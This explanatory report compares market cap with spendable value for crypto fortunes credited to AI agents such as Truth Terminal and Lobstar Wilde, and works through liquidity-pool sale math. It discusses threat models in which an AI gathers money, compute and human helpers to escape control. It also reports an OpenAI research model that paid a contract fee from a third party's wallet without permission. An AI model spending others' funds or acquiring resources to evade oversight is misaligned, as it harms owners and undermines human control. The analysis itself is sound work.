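# Market capitalization versus spendable resources for AI-controlled wealth

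## What do a token's market cap and a wallet's balance measure?

Market capitalization (market cap) is the price of one unit of an asset multiplied by the number of units in circulation. Investors use it to rank companies, and crypto tracking websites use it to rank tokens. It became part of the debate on AI risk in October 2024, when social media posts and news reports began to credit AI agents (programs in which a language model takes actions with little supervision) with fortunes in crypto tokens. Some readers took the reports as early evidence that an AI could gather resources by itself. Whether they were right depends partly on what such a fortune could buy, which neither a token's market cap nor a wallet's displayed balance measures.

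### Tokens, wallets and markets

A crypto token is an entry on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, and its holder can transfer it without a bank. CoinMarketCap's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, the help page of a large tracking site, uses "coin" for an asset with its own blockchain, such as bitcoin or ether, and "token" for one that runs on another asset's blockchain. This report uses "token" for both because the difference doesn't affect valuation.

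*Crypto Asset Custody Basics for Retail Investors*, a bulletin from the SEC, the US securities regulator, describes a wallet as a device or program that stores keys. The wallet doesn't contain the tokens themselves. The private key is a randomly generated passcode that authorizes transfers; nobody can change it, and a holder who loses it loses the tokens. The public key works like an e-mail address. Anyone who knows it can send tokens to the wallet, but only someone with the private key can send them out. Strangers can therefore add tokens to a wallet without the owner's request, and someone other than the nominal owner can hold the private key.

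Tokens trade on centralized and decentralized exchanges. A centralized exchange is a company that matches buyers' and sellers' orders in its own books and often keeps its customers' private keys. A decentralized exchange is a set of programs on a blockchain, where anyone can open a market between any two tokens. Most of these markets are liquidity pools, in which a program holds a stock of two tokens and trades one for the other. A formula sets the price based on how much of each token the pool holds. The more a trader sells to the pool at once, the lower the average price they receive.

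The two kinds of token that matter most here are memecoins and stablecoins. A memecoin is themed on a joke, a celebrity or a trend. The SEC's *Staff Statement on Meme Coins* likens memecoins to collectibles, because demand and speculation drive their value and they give holders no right to a business's income or assets. A stablecoin is meant to stay at one dollar, and is usually backed by a company that holds reserves and redeems it. Traders treat stablecoins as dollars, and most calculations of what a token sale brings in count them as dollars too.

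### One price, three figures

Three figures recur in reports of crypto wealth, and each multiplies the same price by a different quantity.

- Marked value = latest price × tokens in the holding
- Market cap = latest price × tokens in circulation
- Fully diluted valuation = latest price × the largest number of tokens that will ever exist

CoinGecko's *Methodology*, published by another large tracking site, gives the example of a token called 0x, where 583,209,787 tokens at $0.25 each make a market cap of $145,802,446.75. The price in this calculation can come from a very small sale. Suppose someone creates 150,000,001 coins and persuades a friend to buy one for a dollar. The latest price is now $1 and the market cap is $150,000,001. The creator still holds 150 million coins, so any wallet program that can find the price will display a balance of $150 million, though only one dollar has changed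 hands. The sale is evidence only that one person would pay a dollar for one coin, not of what a second coin would sell for, let alone the remaining 150 million.

CoinGecko averages a token's latest prices from as many as 600 markets, weighting them by trading volume and dropping outliers, so for bitcoin "the last trade" means an average over many trades. This safeguard is weaker for tokens with few markets, where a holder would need it. For a token with fewer than three markets, CoinGecko counts a price as an outlier only if it has moved more than a hundredfold from the previous one, though its staff can intervene. If a token has only one pool, its price is the one left by the last trade in that pool, however small the trade was.

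The trade that set a token's price may also have happened long ago. *A Midsummer Meme's Dream* (Mongardini and Mei, 2025) tracked the prices of 20,327 memecoins for three months from October 2024. The prices of 6,462 of them, nearly a third, never moved because nobody traded them. A wallet holding one of these coins would have shown the same dollar balance throughout.

Averaging many prices does not solve the deeper problem that each is the price of a small amount. *The Pairing Bias* (Li, 2026), a study written with Jiahua Xu of University College London, makes this precise. If every holder of a token sells the same share of their tokens, the total proceeds divided by that share approach the market cap as the share shrinks towards zero, and fall as it grows. Market cap is thus what the holders would collect if selling had no effect on the price, which is true only when they sell next to nothing.

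Companies have market caps too, and nobody could sell all of a large company's shares at the latest quoted price either. CoinMarketCap compares its count of circulating tokens to a listed company's public float. But investors have a reason to buy a share when its price drops, because it carries a claim on the company's profits and assets. Without such a claim, a memecoin that loses people's attention may not attract many buyers again at any lower price.

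### White's case against the figures

Molly White gives the fullest popular critique in *No, Trump didn't make $50 billion from his memecoin*, an issue of a newsletter on the crypto industry. In an example like the one above, White imagines a billion "MollyCoins", which have a market cap of $1 billion once one of them sells for a dollar. White then considers the case where the buyer pays with another token.

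In most crypto trades, the buyer pays with another token, such as ether, and the tracking site converts the payment into dollars at that token's latest price. Suppose there are as many MollyCoins as units of ether, and someone swaps one MollyCoin for one ether. MollyCoin now has the same market cap as ether, about $406 billion when White wrote, and the two together appear to be worth $812 billion, although no dollars have entered the market. Whatever money backs ether is counted twice in that total, and adding a third token that trades against MollyCoin would count it again.

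White calls the example contrived, but Li's data from October 2026 contain a real one. Ten tokens on the Ethereum blockchain, with a combined market cap of $1.91 billion, can be converted to dollars only through a token named ELEVATE. ELEVATE's own price rests on $17,700 worth of ether. Li calculates that the ten tokens and ELEVATE together could bring in at most $99,700, about one dollar for every $19,000 of market cap. A token that others must pass through to reach dollars is called a hub token. Excluding ether, bitcoin and stablecoins, 76.3% of market cap on Ethereum gets its dollar price through at least one hub. Ether is the most common hub, and most hubs have far more liquidity than ELEVATE, so the typical distortion is much smaller.

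An issuer can also produce this effect on purpose, as Li describes. The issuer creates tokens A and B, puts large amounts of both into a shared pool, then opens a second pool that pairs B with a few dollars of a stablecoin. The issuer can then give A any market cap and a pool that looks deep, but A and B together can never sell for more than the few dollars in the second pool.

White next complains about fake trades. In wash trading, a person sells a token back and forth between wallets that they or an accomplice control, to imitate demand. Mongardini and Mei looked for it among 707 memecoins that had more than doubled in price in three months. They flagged days on which trading volume jumped more than sixfold while the price barely moved, then searched the transaction records for traders who had bought and sold almost the same amount of the token on the same day. They found such traders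 in 271 of the 707. Because they picked these tokens for their exceptional gains, that share is weak evidence about memecoins in general.

This kind of wash trading inflates volume, so holders expect buyers who do not exist. Manipulators can also raise the price directly, since a small purchase from a nearly empty liquidity pool can multiply both the price and the market cap. Of the 47 memecoins in Mongardini and Mei's data with market caps above $1 billion, more than half had less than $1,000 of liquidity. One of them, catgirl, had a market cap of $151 billion and almost no liquidity. Holders of some tokens cannot sell at any price, because the creators programmed the tokens so that only the creators can sell. Mongardini and Mei found that a security service had flagged 28 of the 707 fast-rising tokens for this. A wallet can still display a dollar value for such a token.

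White criticizes fully diluted valuation most sharply, and thinks journalists should not publish it at all. White was writing about the memecoin that Donald Trump launched on January 17, 2025. With the token trading at around $53 and 200 million tokens in circulation, White put the market cap at about $10.7 billion, and called even that figure highly questionable. Newspapers reported between $20 billion and $70 billion, depending on the hour, because they multiplied the price by the one billion tokens that the project planned to release over three years. Treating the result as wealth means assuming that the price would hold while the supply grew fivefold, and that buyers would bring in more than $40 billion in new money.

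By November 9, 2026, the price had fallen to $1.14, with 282 million tokens in circulation, according to Daodu (2026) in *The TRUMP Coin Just Hit an All-Time Low*. With these figures, the same three formulas give very different results.

| Figure | Soon after launch, at about $53 | November 9, 2026, at $1.14 |
|---|---|---|
| Marked value of 1,000 tokens | $53,000 | $1,140 |
| Market cap | about $10.7 billion | about $320 million |
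| Fully diluted valuation | about $53 billion | $1.14 billion |

The collapse shows that the fully diluted figure was a poor estimate of future wealth, since nearly three quarters of the planned tokens were still not in circulation when the price reached its low. It does not show what the holders could have sold for in January 2025, because a price can fall for many reasons. Daodu attributes the latest drop to the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections.

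Even the smaller supply figure, circulating supply, may be unreliable. CoinGecko and CoinMarketCap subtract tokens that the issuer has locked, but they rely on the issuer for much of the information, and "circulating" only means that a token could be traded in principle. White notes that the 999,999,999 MollyCoins that have never left their creator's wallet could count as circulating.

### Where the figures do work

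White accepts that price times quantity works well for fairly small amounts of popular tokens, and says someone with a few hundred ether could probably sell them at the quoted price, less fees. Ether traded at about $3,400 when White wrote, so 300 ether came to about $1 million. An AI agent that controlled that much ether could have sold it for close to $1 million, but an agent with $1 million in an obscure memecoin might have raised only a few thousand dollars, or nothing.

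So the size of a holding has to be compared with the size of the market it would be sold into. *Serial Rug-Pull-Like Exits on Pump.fun* (2026) derives the exact factor by which marked value exceeds sale proceeds in the kind of pool where many new memecoins start trading. This factor grows with the number of tokens for sale relative to the number already in the pool. A holder of a tiny position in a small memecoin can get nearly the displayed price. Large sales can sharply lower even bitcoin's price, at least on a single exchange. According to White, a handful of accounts drove its price on the BitMEX exchange from around $66,000 to as low as $8,900 in March 2024, while the price elsewhere held up.

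### Why the distinction matters for AI risk

In many accounts of how an advanced AI could escape human control, the system first acquires money, then uses it to get computing power and human help. In October 2024, a post on X appeared to describe this first step. It was about Truth Terminal, a chatbot account that the designer Andy Ayrey had set up and that had begun promoting a joke religion. The investor Marc Andreessen had sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. According to the post, which Ettinger quotes in *Is an AI that developed its own meme-based religion about to become...*, the chatbot had now "spawned a (horrifying?) crypto worth $150 MILLION". Others presented the episode as an AI that had charmed people into giving it resources.

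The $150 million was the market cap of a memecoin named GOAT, so it had all the weaknesses of a market cap. It also included every holder's tokens, most of which belonged to other people. A sceptic whom Ettinger quotes put the contents of the bot's wallet at $300,000, which is 0.2% of the $150 million and was also marked to market. The same sceptic disputed the story of persuasion, saying that people had sent the bot memecoins for free and that it had neither planned the windfall nor manipulated anyone. An unrelated person had created the token.

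These corrections weaken the claim but don't refute it. A few hundred thousand dollars would still buy a lot of computing time, and gifts are resources whether or not the recipient set out to get them. Serious observers still saw the case as a sign of things to come. Arkham, a blockchain data firm, called the bot potentially the first AI millionaire in *Terminal Of Truths* (2024) and predicted that agents would hire freelancers and pay for servers without passing a bank's identity checks. In *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent Millionaire* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar saw it as an early sign of a strange new economy of AI agents. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, had earlier proposed replacing the Turing test with a test of whether a machine can make a million dollars. If a marked value counts, a bot can pass that test because strangers have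 sent it tokens that nobody else will buy.

A better measure for this purpose is spendable value, the worth of the goods and services that a holder could obtain. Turning a balance into a purchase takes four steps, and the holder can lose value at each. First, the agent itself, and not only the person who runs it, must be able to use the private key. In Truth Terminal's case, Ettinger could not establish how the bot interacted with its wallet, if it did at all. Second, the agent must sell the tokens, which turns their marked value into proceeds in dollars or stablecoins, often through a hub token. Third, intermediaries must allow the transaction. An off-ramp, the service that turns tokens into money in a bank account, will normally ask for proof of identity and may refuse tokens whose origin it distrusts, and a stablecoin's issuer may be able to freeze it in the holder's wallet. Fourth, a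 supplier must accept the payment and deliver. If a server company or freelancer accepted the memecoin itself, the agent could skip the sale and the off-ramp, but the supplier would then have to find a buyer for the tokens in the same market.

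## How much of the wealth credited to AI agents did they hold and control?

Truth Terminal, the chatbot in the "$150 million" post, is the best-documented case of an AI credited with a fortune. Its reported wealth rose from about $300,000 in October 2024 to a peak of more than $66 million in early 2025. People held the keys to its wallets throughout, so the bot could not have spent any of it by itself.

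### How the wallet filled

Andy Ayrey built Truth Terminal by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 language model on chat logs from an earlier experiment, in which two copies of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus talked to each other without human involvement. Their conversations produced a joke religion based on an obscene internet meme. According to *Truth Terminal*, a profile on Solana Compass, a website about the Solana blockchain, the bot is a language model with tools for reading and writing posts on X and does not run on a blockchain. Its first post appeared in June 2024.

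About a month later, Marc Andreessen sent the $50,000 in bitcoin. The bot had told Andreessen that it needed money for hardware, technical support and a stipend for Ayrey, and Andreessen called the payment a grant with no strings attached. Ettinger reported in the Daily Dot that the payment was 0.866 bitcoin and that whoever controlled the receiving wallet had moved most of it on through other wallets.

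Accounts differ on who received this gift. The lawyer Niklas Schmidt, in *When AI Agents Become Crypto Millionaires*, stresses that Andreessen paid an AI rather than a company or a human. The journalist Burt Helm describes the payment as an apparent attempt to help fund Ayrey's project. The transfer fits both descriptions, because a blockchain records the address that received the bitcoin but not whom the sender meant to benefit.

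GOAT appeared on October 10, 2024, when an anonymous account replied to one of the bot's posts with a link to the new token. Ayrey says neither he nor the bot created it. He asked the model several times whether it backed the token, got a yes each time, and approved a post endorsing it. Andreessen later said he had no part in creating GOAT and owned none of it.

Fans then persuaded the chatbot to give them a wallet address and sent it nearly two million GOAT, according to *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding*, an article on the crypto news site Blockworks. In a caption to a picture of the exchange, Arkham described the bot as "creating a wallet and replying with their address". But the post only let people send the bot tokens, and did not show who held the private key.

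Other people soon sent the wallet unsolicited tokens. Less than two weeks after GOAT's launch, it held more than 300 different tokens, most with no real value. Blockworks compares the wallet to a billboard. Someone who launches a memecoin can create a billion units for almost nothing and send a share to a wallet that many traders watch. If some of those traders notice the name and buy, the price rises and the sender can sell the units they kept. The bot's share also rises in value on paper, even if its keyholders could never sell it.

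The largest of these early gifts was a token called SCOOP. Traders searching the logs of the Claude conversations found an outline for a memecoin in which the speaker wanted to hold half of the supply. Someone launched the token and sent the requested share to Truth Terminal. That holding had a marked value of over $7 million one morning and $4.4 million later the same day. To sell all of it, the keyholders would have needed buyers for as many tokens as all the other holders owned combined.

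Fartcoin, another memecoin that later affected the wallet's value, began in a similar way. In one logged conversation, Truth Terminal listed ideas for raising money and picked that name as its favorite. Unknown traders found the log and launched the token.

### Market cap, marked value and money spent

News reports often conflated GOAT's market cap, the value of the bot's wallet at market prices, and the money anyone raised or spent from the wallet. The table lists them separately.

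| When | GOAT's market cap | Marked value of the bot's wallet | Reported sales or spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | GOAT did not exist | $50,000 in bitcoin | Most of the bitcoin moved to other wallets |
| Mid-October 2024 | $150 million | about $300,000 | None |
| About a week after launch | just under $300 million | over $500,000 | None |
| Under two weeks after launch | over $800 million | at least $4.4 million, from SCOOP alone | None |
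| January 2025 | below its peak of over $1 billion | $43 million | Private sale of FARTCOIN |
| Early 2025, at the wallet's peak | below its peak | over $66 million | No further sales |
| June 2026 | about $10 million | about $50,000 in GOAT, if its share had not changed | No further sales |

Before the SCOOP gift, the wallet's reported value rose roughly in step with GOAT's price. IQ.wiki, a crypto encyclopedia, values the wallet's 1.93 million GOAT at more than $832,000 at a time when the market cap was above $400 million, or about 0.2% of the total. The $300,000 reported when the market cap was $150 million was also 0.2%. The next report, from Blockworks, is roughly consistent with that share, putting the wallet at more than $500,000 with the market cap just under $300 million. The bot held a fixed number of tokens, so these increases came from other people paying more for GOAT rather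 than from the bot's own trading.

Lazar says the bot became a millionaire on October 20, 2024, and Schmidt puts its holdings at $1.5 million. Both claims are plausible for a wallet of this kind in late October if its holdings are valued at market prices. Even with GOAT's market cap at $1 billion, the original gift would have been worth only about $2 million at the market price.

The rise to tens of millions came from other tokens. Hristina Vasileva, in *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal*, reported a portfolio of more than 500 memecoins worth $43 million in January 2025. More than half of that value, over $25 million, depended on the price of BORI, an obscure memecoin that someone had sent to the wallet as a gift. Vasileva added that the keyholders could not readily sell the donated tokens without "essentially killing the projects".

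The $66 million peak comes from the blockchain data service Dune, as reported by the BBC and cited by Solana Compass. Almost all of it was memecoins that fans had sent to the bot's wallet. According to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*, Ayrey said in October 2024 that he personally held 1.25 million GOAT that others had given him, nearly two thirds as many as the bot had. He also said he had not traded since the excitement began, because he knew too much about how the project worked and it would not be fair.

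Much less is on record about money that left the wallet. The main known sale is the private sale of FARTCOIN on January 21, 2025. Ayrey's team used part of the proceeds to buy more GOAT, which is another memecoin rather than a good or service. Ayrey said the project now had enough capital to hire a team, give grants and buy equipment such as GPUs, the chips that run AI models. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* presents these as things the project could afford and doesn't list any purchases. The sale must have brought in real money, since the buyer had to pay with something, but the evidence for spending it on goods is mostly stated intentions.

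By June 2026, GOAT's market cap had fallen to about $10 million, some 99% below its peak, with about $0.5 million of liquidity. Solana Compass says only that the wallet's value has fallen a long way. In January 2025 the wallet held around 0.5% of all GOAT, which Ayrey planned to keep. If it still had that share in June 2026, its GOAT was worth about $50,000 at the market price, the same as Andreessen's original gift.

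### Who could move the tokens

A wallet's named owner may not control its keys. The named owner is whoever owns the tokens according to the public, a contract or the law, while the controller is whoever can sign a transfer with the private key. Because the blockchain checks only the signature, a controller can spend tokens that belong to someone else, and an owner without the key has to ask the controller to transfer them. The two roles coincide for most people with a wallet on their phone, but they never did for Truth Terminal.

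Blockworks noted in October 2024 that the bot could not yet sign transactions, and called that ability the key remaining step. In the statement ChainCatcher reported, Ayrey said that he managed the bot's wallet, would transfer it to a trust or similar legal entity, and would leave its holdings alone until there was a transparent way of making decisions. For about three months, the bot's fortune was therefore controlled by a person who had promised not to use it.

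On October 29, attackers took over Ayrey's personal X account and used it to promote a fake token, making about $600,000 before its price collapsed. They did not get into the bot's account or wallets, but the team moved the funds to new wallets as a precaution. To do this, the people involved had to be able to sign for everything the bot was said to own, and they did not need the bot's cooperation.

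By December 2024, moving the funds required the approval of Ayrey and the other members of a Truth Terminal council. A multisignature wallet can enforce such a rule by releasing tokens only when several people sign with separate keys. The rule can also rest on one keyholder's promise to consult the others, which makes it easier to steal the funds or pressure a single person into releasing them. The difference matters less for the bot, because it had no key in either arrangement.

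In January 2025, Ayrey announced a foundation to manage the wallets and the project's intellectual property. This appears to be the non-profit that Solana Compass calls the Truth Collective, which is meant to own both until an AI can legally own things. Ayrey described the foundation as a short-term solution on the way to making Truth Terminal an autonomous entity. Solana Compass says that Ayrey set up the Truth Collective in early 2025, but also that the project's roadmap still lists the "legal container" as in progress, so it is unclear how far the legal work has got.

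Tax was part of the reason for a foundation. Vasileva reports that lawyers were looking for a way to assign the tokens to Truth Terminal without leaving Ayrey a large tax bill on their paper value. Suppose a tax office treated the whole $43 million as Ayrey's income and charged 30%. He would owe $12.9 million in cash on a portfolio he could not readily sell. The legal owner of a memecoin fortune could therefore owe more than the tokens would bring in. An AI isn't a legal person and can't owe the tax itself, so a person or organization has to be the owner for tax purposes.

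The bot also depended on people for ordinary purchases. Ayrey said the bot had created a website for GOAT and helped register the domain name. Protos' *Crypto's most popular AI 'bot' Truth Terminal can't launch its own website* reports that the registration relied on Ayrey's two-factor authentication, which sends a security code to a person's phone or app. A human then had to get the registrar, GoDaddy, to fix a technical fault. Before anyone did, a hacker apparently took over the site and used it to steal from visitors. A domain name costs very little, so money was not the obstacle.

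### Agents that could sign

Vasileva wrote in January 2025 that humans controlled the wallets of all AI agents. Schmidt claims nearly the opposite, that crypto lets agents hold assets and influence markets without bank accounts or human oversight. The technology does allow this, since a program can store a private key and sign with it as well as a person can. But in Schmidt's main example, Truth Terminal, humans oversaw every token.

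Schmidt also says that bots and AI agents appear to generate more than $2 trillion of stablecoin activity a month. This figure is weak evidence of how much wealth they control because it measures the volume of transfers. A program that sends the same dollar back and forth a thousand times adds a thousand dollars to the total. The figure also counts automated trading programs together with AI agents, and it doesn't show who could override either.

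Few later agents have both a documented balance and a clear record of who held the keys, so ranking them by wealth would be mostly guesswork. Two cases from 2026 show agents moving tokens. In one, Lobstar Wilde, an agent with its own memecoin, sent a large holding to a stranger by mistake, so in practice it could make transfers without a person checking each one.

OpenAI disclosed the other case, which was reported in October in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol AI Model Spent Unauthorized ETH to Deploy Smart Contract* (Ishtiaque, 2026). An internal research version of the GPT-5.6 Sol model was trying to deploy a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. Deployment requires a fee in ether, which the model paid from a third party's wallet without permission. The wallet was on a test network, where developers try out programs with ether that is not meant to have any market value, so the model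 gained almost nothing in dollars.

However, unlike Truth Terminal, the model could get a payment signed when its task called for one, even though the money belonged to someone else. It would not appear on a list of AI agents by wealth, because nobody ever called the wallet its own. Yet the same behavior on the main Ethereum network, with a wallet holding real ether or stablecoins, would have given it funds it could spend at once. The wallets an agent can sign for are a better guide to what it could do with money than the wallets that carry its name.

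Only people could sign transactions for the reported fortune of up to $66 million. Lobstar Wilde could sign for tokens that people regarded as its own, while OpenAI's model spent from a wallet that belonged to someone else.

### Spending through willing helpers

An AI may not need the keys to its wallet if the people who hold them want to spend on its behalf. The beneficiary of a trust can't sign the trust's checks, but still gets the house or the education that the trustees pay for. Devoted helpers could get an agent most of what money buys, partly because they can do things that a private key can't, such as open a bank account, show a passport, sign a lease or phone a domain registrar. Without helpers, an agent might be unable to do much with its tokens even if it held the keys.

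Truth Terminal offers some support for this view. The bot's posts asked for money for hardware, and Andreessen sent some. In *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, an interview for the Collective Intelligence Project, Agnew quotes Ayrey as saying that the model had persuaded him to act on its behalf "through the sheer force of its humor and stickiness". Ayrey's plans for the money included GPUs and what ChainCatcher calls "self-improvement infrastructure" for the bot, which are among the first things an AI buys in accounts of how one might escape control.

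It is harder to say how much of this the bot did itself. Ayrey approved its posts. He told the BBC that if a draft looked harmful, he asked for more options and picked the one that best matched what the AI seemed to want. In the interview with Agnew, he said he steered the model by choosing among branches of its output, and that he was unsure whether the agent was the model, the ideas in it, or the bot as a whole. His choices therefore helped shape the text that charmed donors. The cognitive scientist Fabian Stelzer told the BBC that today's models have no desires when nobody is prompting them, and compared the interest in Truth Terminal to an audience's willing suspension of disbelief.

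Ayrey also had reasons to help. He held a large amount of GOAT, the bot had asked for a stipend for him, and its fame drew attention to his research. He may have been sincere about being persuaded, but his help is weak evidence of what an AI could get from someone with nothing to gain.

The disagreement depends on what helpers do when they no longer approve of the AI's requests. As long as they approve, it makes little practical difference who holds the keys. If the AI asks for something they think is dangerous, or that would make them lose their savings or their freedom, they can refuse. An AI without keys can then only persuade or deceive them, or find someone else. Truth Terminal never seriously tested this, because most of its requests were harmless. A more capable model might be better at keeping its helpers loyal, or at hiding what a purchase was for, but the helpers would still be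 identifiable people whom a court could order to stop.

Helpers don't get a better price for the tokens either. In January 2025, Ayrey and the project's finance committee had the authority to sell the FARTCOIN on the open market, but they expected that selling so much there would crash the price. They chose a private buyer instead and made the buyer agree not to resell in a way that would move the price.

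## Why does selling a large holding push its price down?

Ayrey's committee expected that selling its FARTCOIN on the open market would crash the price, because each buyer wants only a limited amount and will pay only up to a certain price. A small sale goes to the highest bidder, but a larger one uses up that bid, and the seller has to accept successively lower ones. In a liquidity pool, a formula sets the price instead of individual buyers, so a seller can calculate the proceeds in advance if nobody else trades first.

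### Selling into an order book

A centralized exchange keeps an order book, which lists the price and quantity of each offer to buy or sell. An offer to buy is called a bid. Suppose a token last traded at $1.00 and someone wants to sell 10,000 tokens at once.

| Bid | Tokens wanted at that price | What the seller receives |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 1,000 | $1,000 |
| $0.95 | 2,000 | $1,900 |
| $0.80 | 5,000 | $4,000 |
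| $0.50 | 10,000 | $1,000 for the last 2,000 tokens |

The tokens had a marked value of $10,000 but sold for $7,900, an average of $0.79 each, so the slippage is 21%. The best remaining bid is $0.50, so the price impact is 50%. *Optimal execution on Uniswap v2/v3 under transient price impact* (2026) defines both terms the same way for pools. Price impact is larger because it depends only on the price left after the sale, while slippage depends on the average price across the whole sale. The seller bears the slippage, but the marked value of everyone else's tokens also falls by half.

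An order book shows only the bids already placed. Donier and Bonart (2014), in *A million metaorder analysis of market impact on the Bitcoin*, studied Mt. Gox, then the main bitcoin exchange. The orders in its book each morning typically equaled 30–40% of that day's trading volume. In stock markets the equivalent share is below 1%, so nearly all of the demand for a stock arrives later in the day. A seller who can wait for those buyers will usually get a better price than one who sells everything to the bids already in the book.

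### Selling into a liquidity pool

Most memecoins trade in liquidity pools, and the most common kind is the constant-product pool. Depositors supply equal values of two tokens, as *An Empirical Study of Market Inefficiencies in Uniswap and SushiSwap* (2022) describes. Let x be the quantity of the memecoin in the pool and y the dollar value of the other token, which is often ether or SOL (the Solana blockchain's own token) rather than a stablecoin. The price of the memecoin is y/x, and the pool accepts any trade that leaves x times y unchanged, apart from a small fee.

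Suppose a pool holds x memecoins and y units of another currency. *Option Pricing on Automated Market Maker Tokens* (2026) shows that someone who adds q memecoins can take out yq/(x + q) units of that currency. The marked value of the q memecoins is M = q × y/x, so q/x = M/y. The seller therefore receives M/(1 + M/y), which is a fraction 1/(1 + M/y) of the marked value.

- Proceeds = M / (1 + M/y)
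- Price after the sale = price before the sale / (1 + M/y)²

The sale multiplies the pool's memecoins by 1 + M/y and divides its dollars by the same factor, so the price, which is the ratio of dollars to memecoins, is divided by the square of that factor. The size of the holding relative to the money in the pool is what matters to the seller.

| Marked value ÷ money in the pool (M/y) | Proceeds as a share of marked value | Fall in price |
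|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 17% |
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 25% | 94% |
| 10 | 9% | 99.2% |
| 100 | 1% | 99.99% |

Under the formula, the proceeds also stay below y however many tokens a person sells, because each further token brings in a smaller share of the dollars left in the pool. *An analysis of Uniswap markets* (2019) treats a trade that would empty one side of the pool as having infinite cost. Holdings valued at $10 million and $1 billion would each bring in a little under $100,000 from a pool with $100,000 on its dollar side.

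Tracking sites usually report a pool's liquidity as the total value of both sides. The two sides are equal in value, so only half of the reported figure is money a seller could take out. Selling slowly helps only if new buyers arrive in the meantime. If nobody else trades, the pool ends up with the same reserves whether the holder sells everything at once or in a thousand pieces.

Some newer pools let depositors choose the price range in which their money will trade, and most choose a range near the current price. *SAiFE-gym* (2026) models the price impact of a sale in these pools as depending on how much money is available close to that price. Suppose that depositors put $150,000 into such a pool to buy a token at prices from the current one down to a quarter of it. Within that range, the pool behaves like an ordinary one with $300,000 on its dollar side. A holder of tokens marked at $100,000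 would get $75,000, compared with $60,000 from an ordinary pool with $150,000. But once someone has sold tokens marked at $300,000, the whole $150,000 is gone and the pool pays nothing for further tokens. Concentrating the money gives better prices to sellers of moderate amounts but doesn't increase the most that the pool can pay out.

### The Lobstar Wilde sale

In February 2026, the AI agent Lobstar Wilde mistakenly sent its tokens to a user on X, who sold them within minutes. The sale is a rare chance to compare the formula with an actual result. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, the OpenAI employee Nik Pash had given the agent a wallet with $50,000 in SOL and the goal of turning it into $1 million. Strangers then created a memecoin called LOBSTAR and sent the agent 5% of the supply. When the user asked for 4 SOL, a little over $300, to treat an uncle's tetanus,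 the agent sent its entire LOBSTAR holding of about 52.4 million tokens.

Coin360, a price-tracking site, puts the gift's marked value at about $441,780, which implies a market cap of $8.8 million. LOBSTAR traded on PumpSwap, an exchange that launched with constant-product pools, according to The Block's *Pump.fun launches DEX called PumpSwap to instantly migrate graduated tokens*. CryptoRank's *Solana AI agent 'Lobstar' gives away meme tokens after social media request* reports that the pool had $300,000 of liquidity when the recipient sold. If that figure covers both sides of the pool, y was about $150,000.

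- M/y = 441,780 / 150,000 ≈ 2.95
- Proceeds = 441,780 / 3.95 ≈ $112,000
- Price after the sale = 1/3.95² ≈ 6% of the price before, a fall of 94%

The formula therefore predicts that the recipient would get a quarter of the marked value from the sale. SolanaFloor and CryptoRank both put the actual proceeds at only around $40,000, or 9% of the marked value.

Fees don't explain the difference, since the 0.25% that PumpSwap charged at its launch would have come to less than $300. The dispute over what the tokens were worth doesn't explain it either. Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot "Accidentally" Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* values them at only about $250,000, but the formula still gives $94,000 at that value. Three other explanations could each account for the whole gap if the numbers were as follows.

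| Possible explanation | What it would take to bring the proceeds down to $40,000 |
|---|---|
| The pool held less money than reported | About $44,000 on the dollar side |
| Other holders sold first | Prior sales of tokens marked at about $174,000, or 2% of the supply |
| The recipient sold only some of the tokens | A sale of about 12% of them |

The second explanation, that other holders sold before the recipient did, is plausible because the transfer was public. SolanaFloor reports that the recipient sold within about fifteen minutes, which left time for others to see the transfer, guess that a sale would follow and sell first. Trading bots may have done the same faster. CryptoRank describes the recipient as "not caring for slippage". A trader can normally set a lowest acceptable price. If the trader doesn't, a bot that sees the order coming can sell just before it and buy back at a lower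 price just after.

The third explanation conflicts with SolanaFloor's report that the recipient sold the entire holding. Finance Magnates reported, more ambiguously, that the recipient was able to sell only about $40,000 because of limited liquidity.

*Lobstar token price recovers 488% after 52M token mishap* (2026), from the Bitcoin Street Journal, a minor news site, reports that the price fell by 80%. If it never fell further, every token sold for at least a fifth of its marked value, and the full holding would have brought in at least $88,000, more than the reported proceeds. So either the recipient kept some tokens, the proceeds were higher than reported, or the price briefly fell by more than 80%. The last is quite possible, because a price chart can miss a low that lasts for seconds. The blockchain records every trade in the pool, but none of these reports gives the pool's reserves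 at the moment of the sale.

Accounts of the original mistake differ too. Finance Magnates reports that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens and sent a thousand times as many, which suggests a misplaced decimal point. However, at Coin360's valuation, 52,439 tokens were worth about $440, well over the roughly $300 the user had asked for. According to SolanaFloor, Pash says the agent's session had crashed and it had lost track of the tokens it already owned. In this account, the agent bought a small amount of LOBSTAR to give away, checked its balance, mistook all 52 million tokens for the new purchase and sent them. The agent blamed its poor arithmetic. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an AI incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, attributes the transfer to a misreading of the request.

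CryptoRank also suggests that someone may have staged the mistake for publicity. Its main evidence is that the publicity worked, but it would have worked just as well after a real accident. Either way, the recipient of the gift was selling into the same pool.

The attention pushed LOBSTAR's market cap to about $13 million within 24 hours, nearly 50% higher than before the gift. This kind of rebound takes little money in a constant-product pool, because buyers only have to put back the dollars the seller took out to restore the original price. If the recipient's $40,000 was all that had left the pool, $40,000 of purchases would have reversed the crash.

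By the time of SolanaFloor's report, the 52 million tokens had a marked value of almost $550,000. CryptoRank reports that liquidity had grown to $455,000. If those figures describe roughly the same moment, a recipient who had waited until then could have sold everything for about $161,000, which is four times what the actual recipient got but only 29% of the marked value.

### The square-root law

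Bitcoin, ether and the shares of large companies have many buyers who respond when the price drops. Someone with a lot to sell in these markets usually splits the sale into small pieces over hours or days. Researchers call the whole series of sales a metaorder and have found that its average effect on the price follows the square-root law.

I = Yσ√(Q/V)

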